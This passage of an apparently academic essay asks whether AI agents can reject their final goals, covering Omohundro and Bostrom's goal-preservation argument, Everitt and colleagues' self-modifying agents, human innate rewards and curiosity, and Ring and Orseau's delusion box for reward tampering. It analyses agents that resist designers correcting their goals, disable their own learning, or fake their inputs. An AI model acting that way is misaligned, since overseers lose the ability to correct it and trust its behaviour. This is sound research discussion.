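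An agent trained on novelty could depart from its reward in the same way. In a building where every unfamiliar room is behind a door, it might learn to go through doors. If its training then stopped and someone moved it to a building it already knew, it could keep going through doors without finding anything new. It would no longer be following its designer's formula, but it wouldn't have compared novelty with doors and chosen doors. The CoinRun agent didn't reject the coin either, because its training had given it no reason to tell the coin from the end of the level.

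## Could an agent come to reject its final goal?

To reject a final goal, which is escape in the fourth sense, an agent would have to think about the goal and decide to drop it. The CoinRun agent did not do this when it ran past the coin. Deutsch argues that any program that can think must be able to reject its goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that a capable agent would nearly always have a reason to keep its goal. Both could be right, since an agent might be able to drop its goal but never have a reason to.

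### Deutsch's argument

In "Beyond Reward and Punishment", Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A general intelligence can think, so it can create new explanations.
2. A thinker has to guess explanations and then criticise the guesses. No fixed test certifies that an explanation is true.
3. Nobody can know in advance which ideas a problem will need, so a thinker must be able to consider any idea.
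4. Objectives are ideas too. A thinker creates them during its search and revises them by the same kind of criticism.
5. A general intelligence therefore has no predetermined objective. It can learn to win at chess, and it can also decline to play.

By contrast, Deutsch says that every improvement in chess engines since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to moves likely to reach the engine's one unchanging goal. He concludes that anyone who wants to build a general intelligence will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, which would rule out nearly every method described so far. Dewey's value learner would presumably fail too, because it shifts its confidence among candidate goals, and Deutsch holds that this kind of updating can't produce a new candidate.

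None of this depends on chance, and Deutsch is happy to assume that the program is deterministic. If it used random numbers, an engineer could replace them with the output of a formula that only looks random, and the program would still be a general intelligence. Deutsch cares instead that nobody could prove from the program's starting state, without running it, that it will never have a particular thought. This property can't be enough for thinking, since a program that printed random letters might eventually print any sentence without understanding it.

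Deutsch also accepts that people are programs. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he distinguishes running a program from executing an algorithm. An algorithm in the mathematical sense must halt once it has computed the function it was designed to compute. Someone who spends a year on an unsolved physics problem might return with a solution, nothing, or an argument that the problem is insoluble. That person was running a program, but not an algorithm for solving the problem. Pinker, a psychologist, accepted the correction and said he had meant any mechanism.

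Pinker objected mainly that goals are independent of knowledge, a view he traced to the philosopher David Hume. He could see why a creative machine would need no limits on its knowledge, but not why it would need no limits on its goals. Deutsch replied that a machine built in 1900 to find new sources of electricity would have failed if it had been unable to think about uranium, which nobody then expected to matter. He added that the machine would have had to choose between steam, electrochemistry and sunlight, and would eventually have reached a dead end unless it could change the values it used to choose.

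The uranium example supports the third premise better than the fourth. It shows that an inventor must be free to think about anything, but not that the inventor must be free to stop wanting electricity, since steam and sunlight are both means of getting it. When Pinker asked why a machine couldn't be a contented slave, Deutsch answered that he wouldn't call such a machine general. So part of his conclusion is true by definition. A machine that designed power stations and never questioned its orders might still be possible, unless he is right that it would reach a dead end.

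### Where do the first standards come from?

Suppose an inventor in 1900 gives up breeding faster cab horses and starts working on engines. The inventor has a good reason to switch only because the horses were a means of getting people across town. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, generalizes this into what he calls Hume's dilemma. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the reason depends on a background standard, which seems to have been the real final goal all along. If the agent has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything.

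The objection, applied to Deutsch, is that criticism needs standards, and a newly built program can't have reached its first standards by criticism. Deutsch can accept this. He compares making a general intelligence to raising a child, and children get their first standards from other people. In the dialogue, he credits modern progress to "traditions of criticism", the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase for inherited habits of questioning inherited ideas.

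I think the best reply is that each criticism needs some standard, but they need not all use the same one. Suppose a chess player starts out caring about winning, understanding the game and keeping its word. It notices that its urge to win makes it repeat safe openings that teach it nothing, so it gives up winning for the sake of understanding. Later it promises a beginner a friendly game, finds that its constant analysis spoils the game, and decides that understanding matters less than it thought. It grows fond of the beginner and eventually breaks a promise to someone else in order to help the beginner. The player had a reason for every change, but none of its three original standards still has the importance it had at the start.

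A critic can ask what settles a conflict between two standards. If the player ranked understanding above winning because it had a larger fixed weight, the weights were the player's top-level rule. Petersen answers that the agent adjusts its beliefs and goals until they are coherent, and treats none of them as beyond revision. He considers coherence substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal. A critic could still call it a top-level rule, since it ranks whole sets of goals, but it would be a very permissive one. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. The standards an agent ends up with would therefore depend heavily on the ones it started with, even if it could revise them all.

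### Why an agent might protect its goal

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have a "drive" to preserve their goals, meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason now to prevent the goal from changing.

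Take a chess agent whose only final goal is to win games. It can edit itself so that it wants interesting games instead, and it expects these results over its next 100 games:

| Choice | Games won | Interesting games |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal of winning | 90 | 20 |
| Switch to the goal of interesting games | 60 | 80 |

The agent makes the choice while it still wants to win, so it keeps its goal, which scores 90 against 60 for switching. If someone else changed its goal to interest, the new agent would refuse to change back, because keeping the new goal would score 80 and changing back would score 20. Neither agent evaluates whether winning or interest is the better goal.

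The argument covers only final goals, not the means to them, such as a favourite opening. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have good reasons to fill out their tax returns, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to.

Petersen discusses a stranger case from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, though she cares about it as much as anyone once Tuesday arrives. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will try to cancel when the day comes, so she has to arrange to be forced, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen suggests that she looks more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference. On that view, an agent with a new final goal might count as a different agent. No agent could then reject its own final goal, but this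 would follow only from how we had chosen to count agents.

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent would change its final goal on purpose. Suppose a tournament organiser admits only players that care about interesting games, and offers 200 games instead of 100. If the chess agent still won 60% of its games after adopting that goal, it would win 120, more than it could out of 100, so changing its goal would serve its present one. An agent might also adopt the goal of keeping its commitments so that others will trade with it, or delete a part of its goal that is unlikely ever to be worth the storage it uses. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.

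Agents that switch for these reasons haven't rejected their old goals in Deutsch's sense, because they switch to get more of what they already want. Bostrom's example of parenthood is less clear. Someone who doesn't especially like children may decide to have one, knowing they will come to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already value becoming someone who cares in this way, or may want the experience of being a parent. Those explanations fit some parents, but he admits that many factors could be involved.

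### Three ways to judge an edit

Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument for goal preservation and found that it depends on how an agent evaluates its future. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score of 1.

Suppose the agent wins 90% of its games, each win is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Its future games are then worth $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$. After the edit every move would score the same, so it would have no reason to play well, and let us say it would lose every game. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which would judge the edit differently:

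| Agent | How it judges the future | Keep the goal | Make the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 9 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will go on playing as it does now | 9 | 9 |
| Realistic | By its present function, taking into account how the edit would change its play | 9 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit. The ignorant agent is indifferent and could make it by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also be optimal by its original utility function. It may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself.

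The proof assumes that the agent knows what each edit would do, and that neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the environment depend on the edits. It also covers only situations the agent reaches. It doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins, because that would leave the agent's utility function unchanged. It also doesn't cover ordinary learning, which Everitt and colleagues don't count as self-modification.

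The framework includes agents that value observations they had thought improbable. If such an agent were realistic, it would protect its curiosity just as the chess agent protects its goal of winning. A realistic agent with some other goal may edit itself to stop exploring if its designers make it explore even when this lowers its expected utility. It would also resist designers who tried to correct a badly specified goal.

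Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well as measured by their original utility function, since they define these agents as maximising it. Deutsch could accept the whole proof and reply that a thinker isn't this kind of agent. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Under that definition he can argue for his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Deutsch would say that the sand-counter doesn't think, so some of their disagreement is about words. The rest is about whether the sand-counter could make discoveries as well as a mind that was free to give up its goal.

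### A change in what the goal means

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) argues that a general AI could be autonomous in Immanuel Kant's sense of giving oneself the law. He calls the Omohundro–Bostrom reasoning the "finality argument" and replies that goals and knowledge are not separate. In his view, an agent understands its goal through its understanding of the world, so the goal can change as the agent learns.

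Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that turns everything into paper clips. Totschnig, borrowing a point from Petersen, asks whether an object still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left for it to hold and nobody left to use it. An AI that decided it didn't would have a reason to stop long before it had used up the world, even though its instruction hadn't changed.

More precise instructions would not solve this, because technical terms depend on theories too. The definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and scientists could revise their understanding of any of these. Totschnig asks what we would do today with an instruction about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. We could conclude that the instruction was meaningless, or try to work out what the people who wrote it would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry.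 Bostrom acknowledges a milder version of the point in a footnote, saying that an agent may have to restate its goal when its basic picture of the world changes.

Totschnig says that this kind of reinterpretation is, for all practical purposes, full autonomy. That seems too strong. If an AI stops making useless paper clips because it better understands what a paper clip is, its goal is still to make paper clips. Its behaviour could greatly surprise its designers even if it never weighed that goal and dropped it.

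His other argument is closer to Deutsch's position. Totschnig holds that a general AI would understand what goals are, including that a goal has authority only if some higher value supports it, and would therefore adopt only goals it considered valid. He calls this argument incontrovertible, but it assumes that what an agent understands about its goals would change what it is motivated to do. An agent could know that nothing justifies its goal and pursue it anyway, just as a smoker can believe there is no good reason to smoke and still smoke. A language model can explain what Kant and Hume thought about the authority of goals, but we can infer little from this alone about what the model pursues. If the agent does drop its goal because a higher value fails to support it, Hume's dilemma applies again, and the higher value looks like the real final goal.

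Totschnig says that if he is right, we needn't fear an AI that makes paper clips forever, but we also can't expect a powerful AI to keep whatever good goal we give it.

### Agents that reason imperfectly

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's paper, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) rejects the claim that a rational agent will never choose an action that changes its goal, because the claim assumes that the agent can predict perfectly. A perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world. The chess agent might install what it believes is a better library of openings and accidentally overwrite its utility function. The change wouldn't trouble the agent, since it would now be judging by the new function.

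Dennis adds that real systems often don't look for the best action. When time is short, an agent may take the first option that seems good enough. Suppose the chess agent accepted any plan expected to win at least 50 games. If it first considered switching to interesting games, which would win 60, it would accept that plan and never consider the one that would win 90. So an agent could knowingly change its final goal without objecting to the original one.

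These are real exceptions to goal preservation, but neither is an example of what Deutsch wants, which is an agent that criticises its goal. In the first case the agent changes its goal by accident, and in the second it does so because it stopped looking for something better.

Dennis also doubts that an agent needs to change its final goal to be autonomous. She imagines an agent whose fixed final goal is to serve humanity. It makes paper clips until it judges that there are enough, then picks something else that people need. She thinks many people would call this agent fully autonomous. In the terms used here, it might escape in the second sense but would not in the fourth. She also points out that if designers can accurately specify values and build them into an agent, its autonomy need not put it beyond their influence.

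### Goals that an agent has to learn

Petersen believes that most final goals are too complicated to program in advance. Even the goal of making paper clips leaves open whether staples, simulated clips or clips 20 nanometres long count. Designers couldn't answer every such question beforehand, so the agent would have to learn what its final goal is.

People seem to do this too. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value company over money, he may have found a better way to get the happiness he always wanted, or he may have chosen a new final goal. These are hard to distinguish because "happiness" is so vague that he has to work out what it consists of. Petersen takes this as evidence that the line between means and final goals is blurred, which would weaken both the argument for goal preservation and Hume's dilemma.

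Petersen then argues that an agent of this kind would become ethical. Its designers' intentions would help determine what its goal meant, and since software can split and copy itself, the agent would find no sharp boundary between its own goals and those of others. Seeking coherence among all these goals would be close to ethical reasoning. Still, Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at only about 30%. He also allows that if designers could specify a paperclip completely by its alloy, shape and size, the agent might have nothing left to learn about its goal, and his argument would not apply. Totschnig thinks this exception is unnecessary, because even those terms could shift in meaning.

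Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that learns its final goal can have a reason to switch off its own learning. Suppose the paper-clip maker currently counts useless clips, and further learning would give it a utility function that doesn't. A realistic agent judges that change by its current function, so it has a reason to prevent it. Dewey's value learner can avoid this problem as long as its rule for interpreting evidence stays fixed. An agent that also revised that rule would need something like Petersen's coherence, and nobody has shown how to build that.

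### Does a capable agent need one fixed goal?

In 2022, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist started a debate on the forum LessWrong by asking why people assume that an advanced AI will pursue a fixed goal. One argument for the assumption is that an agent with conflicting goals has a reason to resolve the conflict. Omohundro's *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) describes a program that is supposed to play both chess and checkers. Whenever it acts, it has to decide how much each game matters, and it can record the answer in a single utility function.

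People are an obvious counterexample, since they are intelligent and sometimes change what they live for. Totschnig reports the usual answer that evolution and society have left people with competing motives and no real final goal, whereas engineers can give a machine a well-defined one. He grants that this explains some changes but thinks that people also change their goals because they come to see value differently. Dennis offers another reason for doubt. In some branches of AI, a goal is a state that the agent either reaches or doesn't before moving on to another, so the agent need not have a final goal. However, these systems do not settle the matter in Deutsch's favour, because researchers have no agreed way for them to add new goals of their own.

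The argument from conflicting goals also has a gap. Suppose the program combines its two goals as

$$U = w \times \text{chess wins} + (1-w) \times \text{checkers wins}$$

where $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Judged only by chess wins, the best weight is 1, and judged only by checkers wins, it is 0. Neither goal can justify a weight of 0.6. If the program already has a rule for trading one game against the other, it has a single goal in all but name, and it only has to write the goal down. If it has no such rule, it can't settle the weight by consulting its present goal, as the argument for goal preservation requires.

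An agent in that position might pick a weight at random or let the stronger habit win. It might also do something closer to what Deutsch describes. Suppose it gave up checkers because it noticed that its only opponent hated losing and had begun to dread their games. It would have considered and dropped one of its final goals, but only because it had also come to care about its opponent.

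## How do human innate rewards compare?

People are the best evidence that a mind can revise its final goals, but they have innate rewards. A newborn likes sugar and dislikes pain without being taught to, much as a robot starts with a reward function its designer wrote. People therefore show how much freedom a learner can have while its built-in rewards stay in place.

### Sweetness and pain at birth

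An infant a few days old has had little chance to learn what is good for it, so its reactions are fairly good evidence of innate reward. In *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities* (1983), researchers gave 23 newborns water, sugar solution, and bitter solutions of urea and quinine. Scorers then analysed videotapes of the infants' faces without knowing which liquid each had tasted. Some expressions appeared with every liquid, but others appeared consistently with one type of taste, and stronger solutions produced these more often. Other mammals react similarly. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, rats typically stick out their tongues after tasting sugar and gape after tasting quinine.

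*fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* (Goksan, Hartley and colleagues, 2015) reports brain scans of ten adults and ten infants less than a week old, taken while their feet were pricked. Of the 20 brain regions that became active in the adults, 18 also became active in the infants. The exceptions were the amygdala, which plays a role in fear, and the orbitofrontal cortex, which responds to how rewarding or unpleasant something is. The researchers conclude that infants probably feel pain much as adults do, though perhaps without every unpleasant aspect of it. They acknowledge that inferring an experience from brain activity is speculative.

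Facial expressions can be misleading too. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* describes sugar solution as an effective painkiller for infants and attributes the effect to the body's own opioids. But Goksan and colleagues cite work in which sugar lowered infants' scores on a clinical pain scale without reducing the brain's response to the painful procedure.

Innate responses can also develop and change. *Behavioural discrimination of noxious stimuli in infants is dependent on brain maturation* reports on 105 infants born or studied between 28 and 41 weeks' gestation. A heel prick produced a pained expression in 69% of them, and a harmless imitation of the procedure produced one in 24%. Older infants were more likely to react to the real prick and less likely to react to the imitation. Taste changes with experience. Forestell and Mennella write in *The Relationship Between Infant Facial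 Expressions and Food Acceptance* that children learn to like what they are fed.

### Learning what leads to a reward

An infant that likes sugar still has to learn what leads to it. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, carries the error signal that temporal difference learning needs. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the idea to recordings that Schultz, Dayan and Montague published in 1997. As *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes the experiment, monkeys received juice, sometimes after a visual signal. If the juice is worth 1 and we ignore discounting, the errors should be:

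| Event | Error before learning | Error after learning |
|---|---|---|
| The signal appears | 0 | 1 |
| The juice arrives | 1 | 0 |
| The juice fails to arrive after the signal | 0 | −1 |

Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments fired more for unexpected juice, did not respond to juice the monkey fully expected, and fired less when expected juice didn't arrive.

Later work showed that dopamine can cause learning. Once a rat has learned that one signal predicts food, it normally learns nothing about a second signal presented alongside the first, because it already expects the food. When Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the second signal.

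Dopamine activity does not fully match temporal difference learning. Dudhabhate and Costa note that many dopamine neurons behave differently, and that dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports another mismatch, in thirsty mice that heard a brief tone before each drop of sugar water. Mice that waited about 60 seconds between trials learned what the tone meant after an average of 94 trials, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed only 8.8, so both groups took roughly an hour and a half. The standard model does not predict this, because it leaves the amount learned from each trial as a free setting. Burke and colleagues favour a model in which a reward makes the animal learn about what came before it.

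This dispute is about the brain's learning rule. A prediction error can only measure whether things went better than expected, and the standard for "better" has to come from something other than the error. Sweetness and pain supply part of that standard, and information may supply another part.

### Animals that pay to find out

Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, collects evidence that animals explore for the sake of exploring. In a 1925 experiment, rats that had not eaten for 24 hours returned to cages with fresh bedding and explored it before eating the food in front of them. In another experiment, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty crossed a floor that gave them painful shocks to reach somewhere new. Nagel also recounts Berlyne's point that play and exploration appear too early in life for an animal to have learned to associate them with food.

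An animal that handles a strange object might only be checking whether it can eat it. A study of octopuses tested this by dropping shellfish and plastic toys into their tanks. The octopuses were more likely to explore the food by touch when hungry, but hunger made no difference to how often they explored the toys. In a related study, most of them went on to play with the toys, for instance by passing them from arm to arm.

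Nagel describes gambling experiments by Wang and Hayden in which rhesus monkeys gave up some juice to learn about chance outcomes, although the information had no clear strategic use.

Pigeons gave up more reward in a 1974 experiment by Kendall, which Gershman describes. One option always led to a reward, after a white light. The other led to a reward half the time, with a green light beforehand if the reward was coming and a red light if it wasn't. The pigeons preferred the second option, even though it gave them half as much reward. When the colours no longer predicted the outcome, they strongly preferred the reliable option.

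If a pigeon correctly expects a reward half the time, the pleasant surprise of a green light (0.5) and the unpleasant surprise of a red one (−0.5) cancel out on average, so enjoying the green light's surprise would not by itself explain a preference for the risky option. Gershman suggests that the delay after the light makes pigeons underestimate the reward, which leaves the average surprise positive. His measure, expected prediction error, is higher for the risky option only if pigeons underestimate its reward by more than they underestimate the reliable option's.

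The pigeons may also have wanted good news rather than information. An experimenter could test this by removing the green light and keeping the red one, so that darkness meant a reward was coming. The pigeons would learn just as much, but they would have no green light to look forward to.

Brain recordings suggest a link between information and reward. Gershman cites a study in which dopamine neurons became more active after cues that promised information and less active after cues that didn't. The size of this difference predicted how strongly the animal preferred the informative cues, though the study did not show that dopamine caused the preference. Schultz (2019), in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, adds that novelty influences an early part of the dopamine response, which does not fully represent prediction error. A burst of dopamine at something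 new is therefore weak evidence by itself that novelty is rewarding.

People also sometimes avoid information. Gershman notes that those at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. If information were always rewarding and nothing else mattered, they would want the test.

### Why evolution might reward curiosity

Evolution favours animals that leave descendants, so one might expect it to have built animals that find only food, safety and reproduction rewarding. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto tested this reasoning in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They treated evolution as a search for the reward function that produces the fittest learners:

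$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the life history of an agent that learns from reward function $r$, and $F(h)$ is its fitness. The average covers many lives in many environments. The agent never sees $F$.

In one experiment, an agent lived in a small grid with two boxes. To get food, it had to find a closed box, open it, and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. Fitness depended only on how often the agent ate. In one version, closed boxes held food throughout the agent's life, and in another, only during the second half.

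Suppose the agent in the second version gets a reward only for eating. For half its life it receives no reward, so it has no reason to learn where the boxes are or how to open them. An agent that also finds open boxes rewarding can practise before the food appears, and then needs to learn only the last step. The reward functions that did best in the search depended on the boxes as well as hunger, and they led to more eating than a reward for eating alone.

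This advantage depends on the agent's limits. An agent with unlimited time to explore and learn could do just as well with fitness as its reward. Real animals have short lives, and some evidence suggests that early exploration helps them too. Nagel describes an experiment in which a noisy remote-controlled car chased rats around an arena with a hidden exit. Only rats raised with toys and tunnels to explore, rather than in bare cages, found their way out within three minutes.

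Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares human evolution to an enormous search over reward functions, brain designs and learning settings. He thinks evolution gave people an innate curiosity drive, and that much simpler animals have one too. In his view, curiosity is one term in the human reward function, and other terms can outweigh it. He gives the example of reading a very boring book because it will help with something he badly wants to do, even though his curiosity pushes him away from it.

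Moreno-Bote and colleagues reverse this order, since under their single objective sugar and water are only means to keep moving and exploring. This is hard to accept as an account of what an individual learns, because newborns already react to sugar and can hardly have discovered that it will help them explore. Evolution could still have made sugar pleasant because well-fed animals can do more. But even if that explains where the pleasure came from, the infant still has more than one innate reward.

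### Twenty algorithms and a fruit fly

If curiosity is innate, we should be able to ask which formula best describes it. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 kinds of intrinsic reward with the behaviour and brain activity of fruit flies. These included rewards for prediction error, learning progress, variety and empowerment.

Each agent controlled a detailed simulation of a fly's body. Ten times a second it chose one of seven actions: walk forward, turn gently or sharply to either side, stop, or groom. It trained for 50 million decisions among obstacles and smells, with only the intrinsic reward. After training ended, the researchers placed the simulated fly on a ball in darkness, copying an earlier experiment with nine real flies.

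In the real flies, the difference in activity between the left and right sides of one small brain region weakly predicted which way a fly would turn about 8 to 15 seconds later. Kutscher and colleagues looked for a similar signal in the agents and also checked how well earlier movements alone predicted the turn. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from movement |
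|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% |

DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") matched the flies best overall. Its predictions were more accurate than the flies' in both columns, but the ratio between the columns was the same, about 1.1. Nine of the 20 methods produced agents that never turned or turned in only one direction. An agent rewarded for learning progress moved quite predictably, but its internal activity predicted turns less accurately than the flies' did.

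DIAYN gives the agent a randomly chosen number, $z$, that stands for a skill. A second network then tries to work out the number from what the agent senses. The reward is

$$r_t = \log q(z \mid \phi_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid \phi_t, z)$$

where $\phi_t$ is what the agent senses, $q$ is the probability the second network gives to the correct skill, and $\pi$ is the probability the agent gave to the action it took. If $q$ is 0.5 and $\pi$ is 0.25, the reward is $-1 + 2 = 1$ bit. The agent therefore does well if each skill leads to recognisably different experiences while its individual actions remain varied.

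Some of DIAYN's skills turned mostly left and others mostly right, with a spread much like that among the nine flies. An untrained version of the same network had a far narrower spread, so the reward widened it. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may have a fairly fixed way of exploring, and that a population of different flies covers more ground.

This may also explain the early signal. An agent whose skill makes it turn left most of the time carries information about its next turn long before making it, without having planned it. Kutscher and colleagues likewise suggest that the signal reflects a lasting strategy rather than individual movements.

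The study shows that a reward for distinguishable skills can reproduce several features of a fly's behaviour, but not that flies have such a reward. The researchers tested seven sets of internal activity for each agent, which gave the agents some advantage in the comparison. They also supplied the seven actions and based the simulated steps on recordings of real flies. If their account of flies is correct, an individual fly has a built-in tendency to explore in a certain way and does not choose it, just as the DIAYN agent does not choose the skill the program assigns it.

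### When a goal becomes a reward

People are much more flexible than this. In Chu and Schulz's pencil experiment, four- and five-year-olds tended to jump for a pencil only when getting it was a game. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, describe similar experiments in which children fetched objects efficiently when asked, but added unnecessary steps in play, such as following a pattern on the floor.

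The children still cared about efficiency. Gershman calls the efficient pursuit of a goal that may be arbitrary "conditional rationality." Even two-year-olds do this in pretend play. When an adult pretended to squirt toothpaste on one of two toy pigs, they cleaned that pig.

A goal can also change what counts as a reward. Molinaro and Collins point out that a runner's satisfaction after a marathon depends on the time the runner was aiming for. Someone who finishes in four hours and five minutes may be delighted after aiming for four and a half hours, but disappointed after aiming for four, because the goal-achievement function is different.

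Molinaro and Collins report that people can immediately treat even a new, neutral outcome as valuable and learn from it, provided it fits their current goal. For example, a person might see two unfamiliar patterns and be told that the blue one is the target. If the left button usually produces the blue pattern, the person can learn to press that button, even though the pattern brings no food or money. When the target changes, the other pattern becomes the reward.

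As Molinaro and Collins acknowledge, the experimenter chooses the goal in most laboratory studies. These studies show that a goal can create a reward, but not that people are free to choose their goals. People also pick up goals from one another, and a goal can get its value from older needs. Someone might decide to become a doctor after seeing others do so, or for the comforts a doctor's salary would buy.

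Still, innate rewards could not specify in advance every goal that people adopt. Molinaro and Collins mention Sudoku, which is too recent for evolution to have produced a specific taste for it. People may have an innate liking for solving puzzles in general, but they still have to invent the puzzles.

### Fasting, contraception and dying for a cause

People also act against what evolution seems to have built them to do. They fast, use contraception, and die for their country or religion. A common reply is that they have not escaped their innate rewards, because one of those rewards outweighed another.

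Contraception fits this reply well. A couple who use it avoid pregnancy but still enjoy sex, so they are following an innate reward even though they have departed from what evolution selected for. If Singh, Lewis and Barto's agents were moved to a world where the boxes were always empty, they might likewise keep opening them without ever eating.

Fasting is a better test because it goes against an innate reward. Suppose a woman skips meals so that her neighbour's children can eat. She may want approval, she may have a habit of self-denial that her parents praised, or she may want the children to have enough food. Two changes would help to tell these apart:

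| Why she skips meals | If she is sure nobody will ever know | If the children now have plenty |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | She eats | She keeps fasting if people still admire her for it |
| Out of habit | She keeps fasting | She keeps fasting, at least for a while |
| To feed the children | She keeps fasting | She eats |

If she fasts in secret and stops as soon as the children have enough, approval and habit are poor explanations. A critic could still argue that she has an innate dislike of seeing children suffer that outweighs her hunger. This hypothesis is reasonable if the critic can predict when the dislike should fade, such as when the children are out of sight. But if the critic assumes whatever inner satisfaction would explain her behaviour, nothing she did could count against the claim.

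A reward signal in her brain could mean either that helping the children is innately rewarding or that she had adopted the goal of helping them and the goal made success rewarding, as with the blue pattern. Researchers would need to find out whether the goal or the reward came first. If an argument changed her mind about the goal and the reward signal then changed too, the goal was probably producing the reward. If a drug weakened the signal and she then lost interest in the children, the reward was probably supporting the goal.

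Dying for a cause raises a further difficulty, since nobody can collect a reward after death. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade might expect a reward in heaven or feel a moment of pride. But he might expect nothing. Years of praise for courage could have trained him to protect his friends, much as Turner argues that reward can shape what an agent does without becoming what it wants. In that case, innate rewards helped shape his character, but he did not act to get one.

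In every version of the fasting example, the woman is still hungry. Her decision changes what she does about the hunger, but not the innate reward behind it.

### People and machines on the four senses

People escape less fully than some machines in the first sense of escape, where no reward is tied to a particular task. Hunger and pain push people to eat and avoid injury. The agents that played Atari games on curiosity alone had no comparable reward.

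People clearly escape in the second sense, since they invent goals that evolution did not build in and no one listed in advance. Machines such as Absolute Zero do too, but within a much narrower range. Absolute Zero could invent endless programming problems, but not a goal like parking in every space of a supermarket car park.

The third sense requires that learning change the rule that chooses goals. Children come to like the foods they grow up with, and adults take on other people's goals, so experience changes how people rank their options. It is harder to tell whether experience changes the most basic rule. A child who learns to like bitter vegetables might be following an innate rule to like whatever is familiar and safe. But nobody has found such a rule for human goals as a whole, whereas most of these machines choose their goals by a formula that anyone can read.

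People come closest to the fourth sense. They can consider what they have been living for and give it up, although they may always judge it by something else they care about. They can do this while still feeling the old reward. Someone who gives up meat for moral reasons may still enjoy the smell of bacon years later.

A comparable machine would be a chess agent that still received a reward for every win but had decided that winning was not worthwhile. If its training continued, each accidental win would make winning more likely, so the decision might not last. Hunger puts similar pressure on people who fast. Many give in, but some fast for as long as they intended.

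## Would a novelty-seeking agent be safer than a reward-seeking one?

A capable machine might interfere with its own sensors so that it received its reward without doing the work, much as an artificial sweetener gives people the pleasure of sugar without the energy. The formal case for novelty-seeking agents is that this would not help them, because an agent can't learn anything from a signal it made up itself.

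### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made this argument in 2011 with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program $d_t$ for the box. The program turns the world's real output, $o^e_t$, into what the agent observes:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

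At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything. The box stands for any way an agent could tamper with its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan in the same way but have different aims:

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward that arrives with its observations | Shows itself the maximum reward |
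| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, judged by its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much it can rule out about the world | Avoids constant use of it |

For the reward-seeking agent, they work out when the box becomes worth using. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, honest work earns $\bar r$ on average, and the agent thinks there is a probability $P$ that it has a delusion box. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which assumes full reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

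$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

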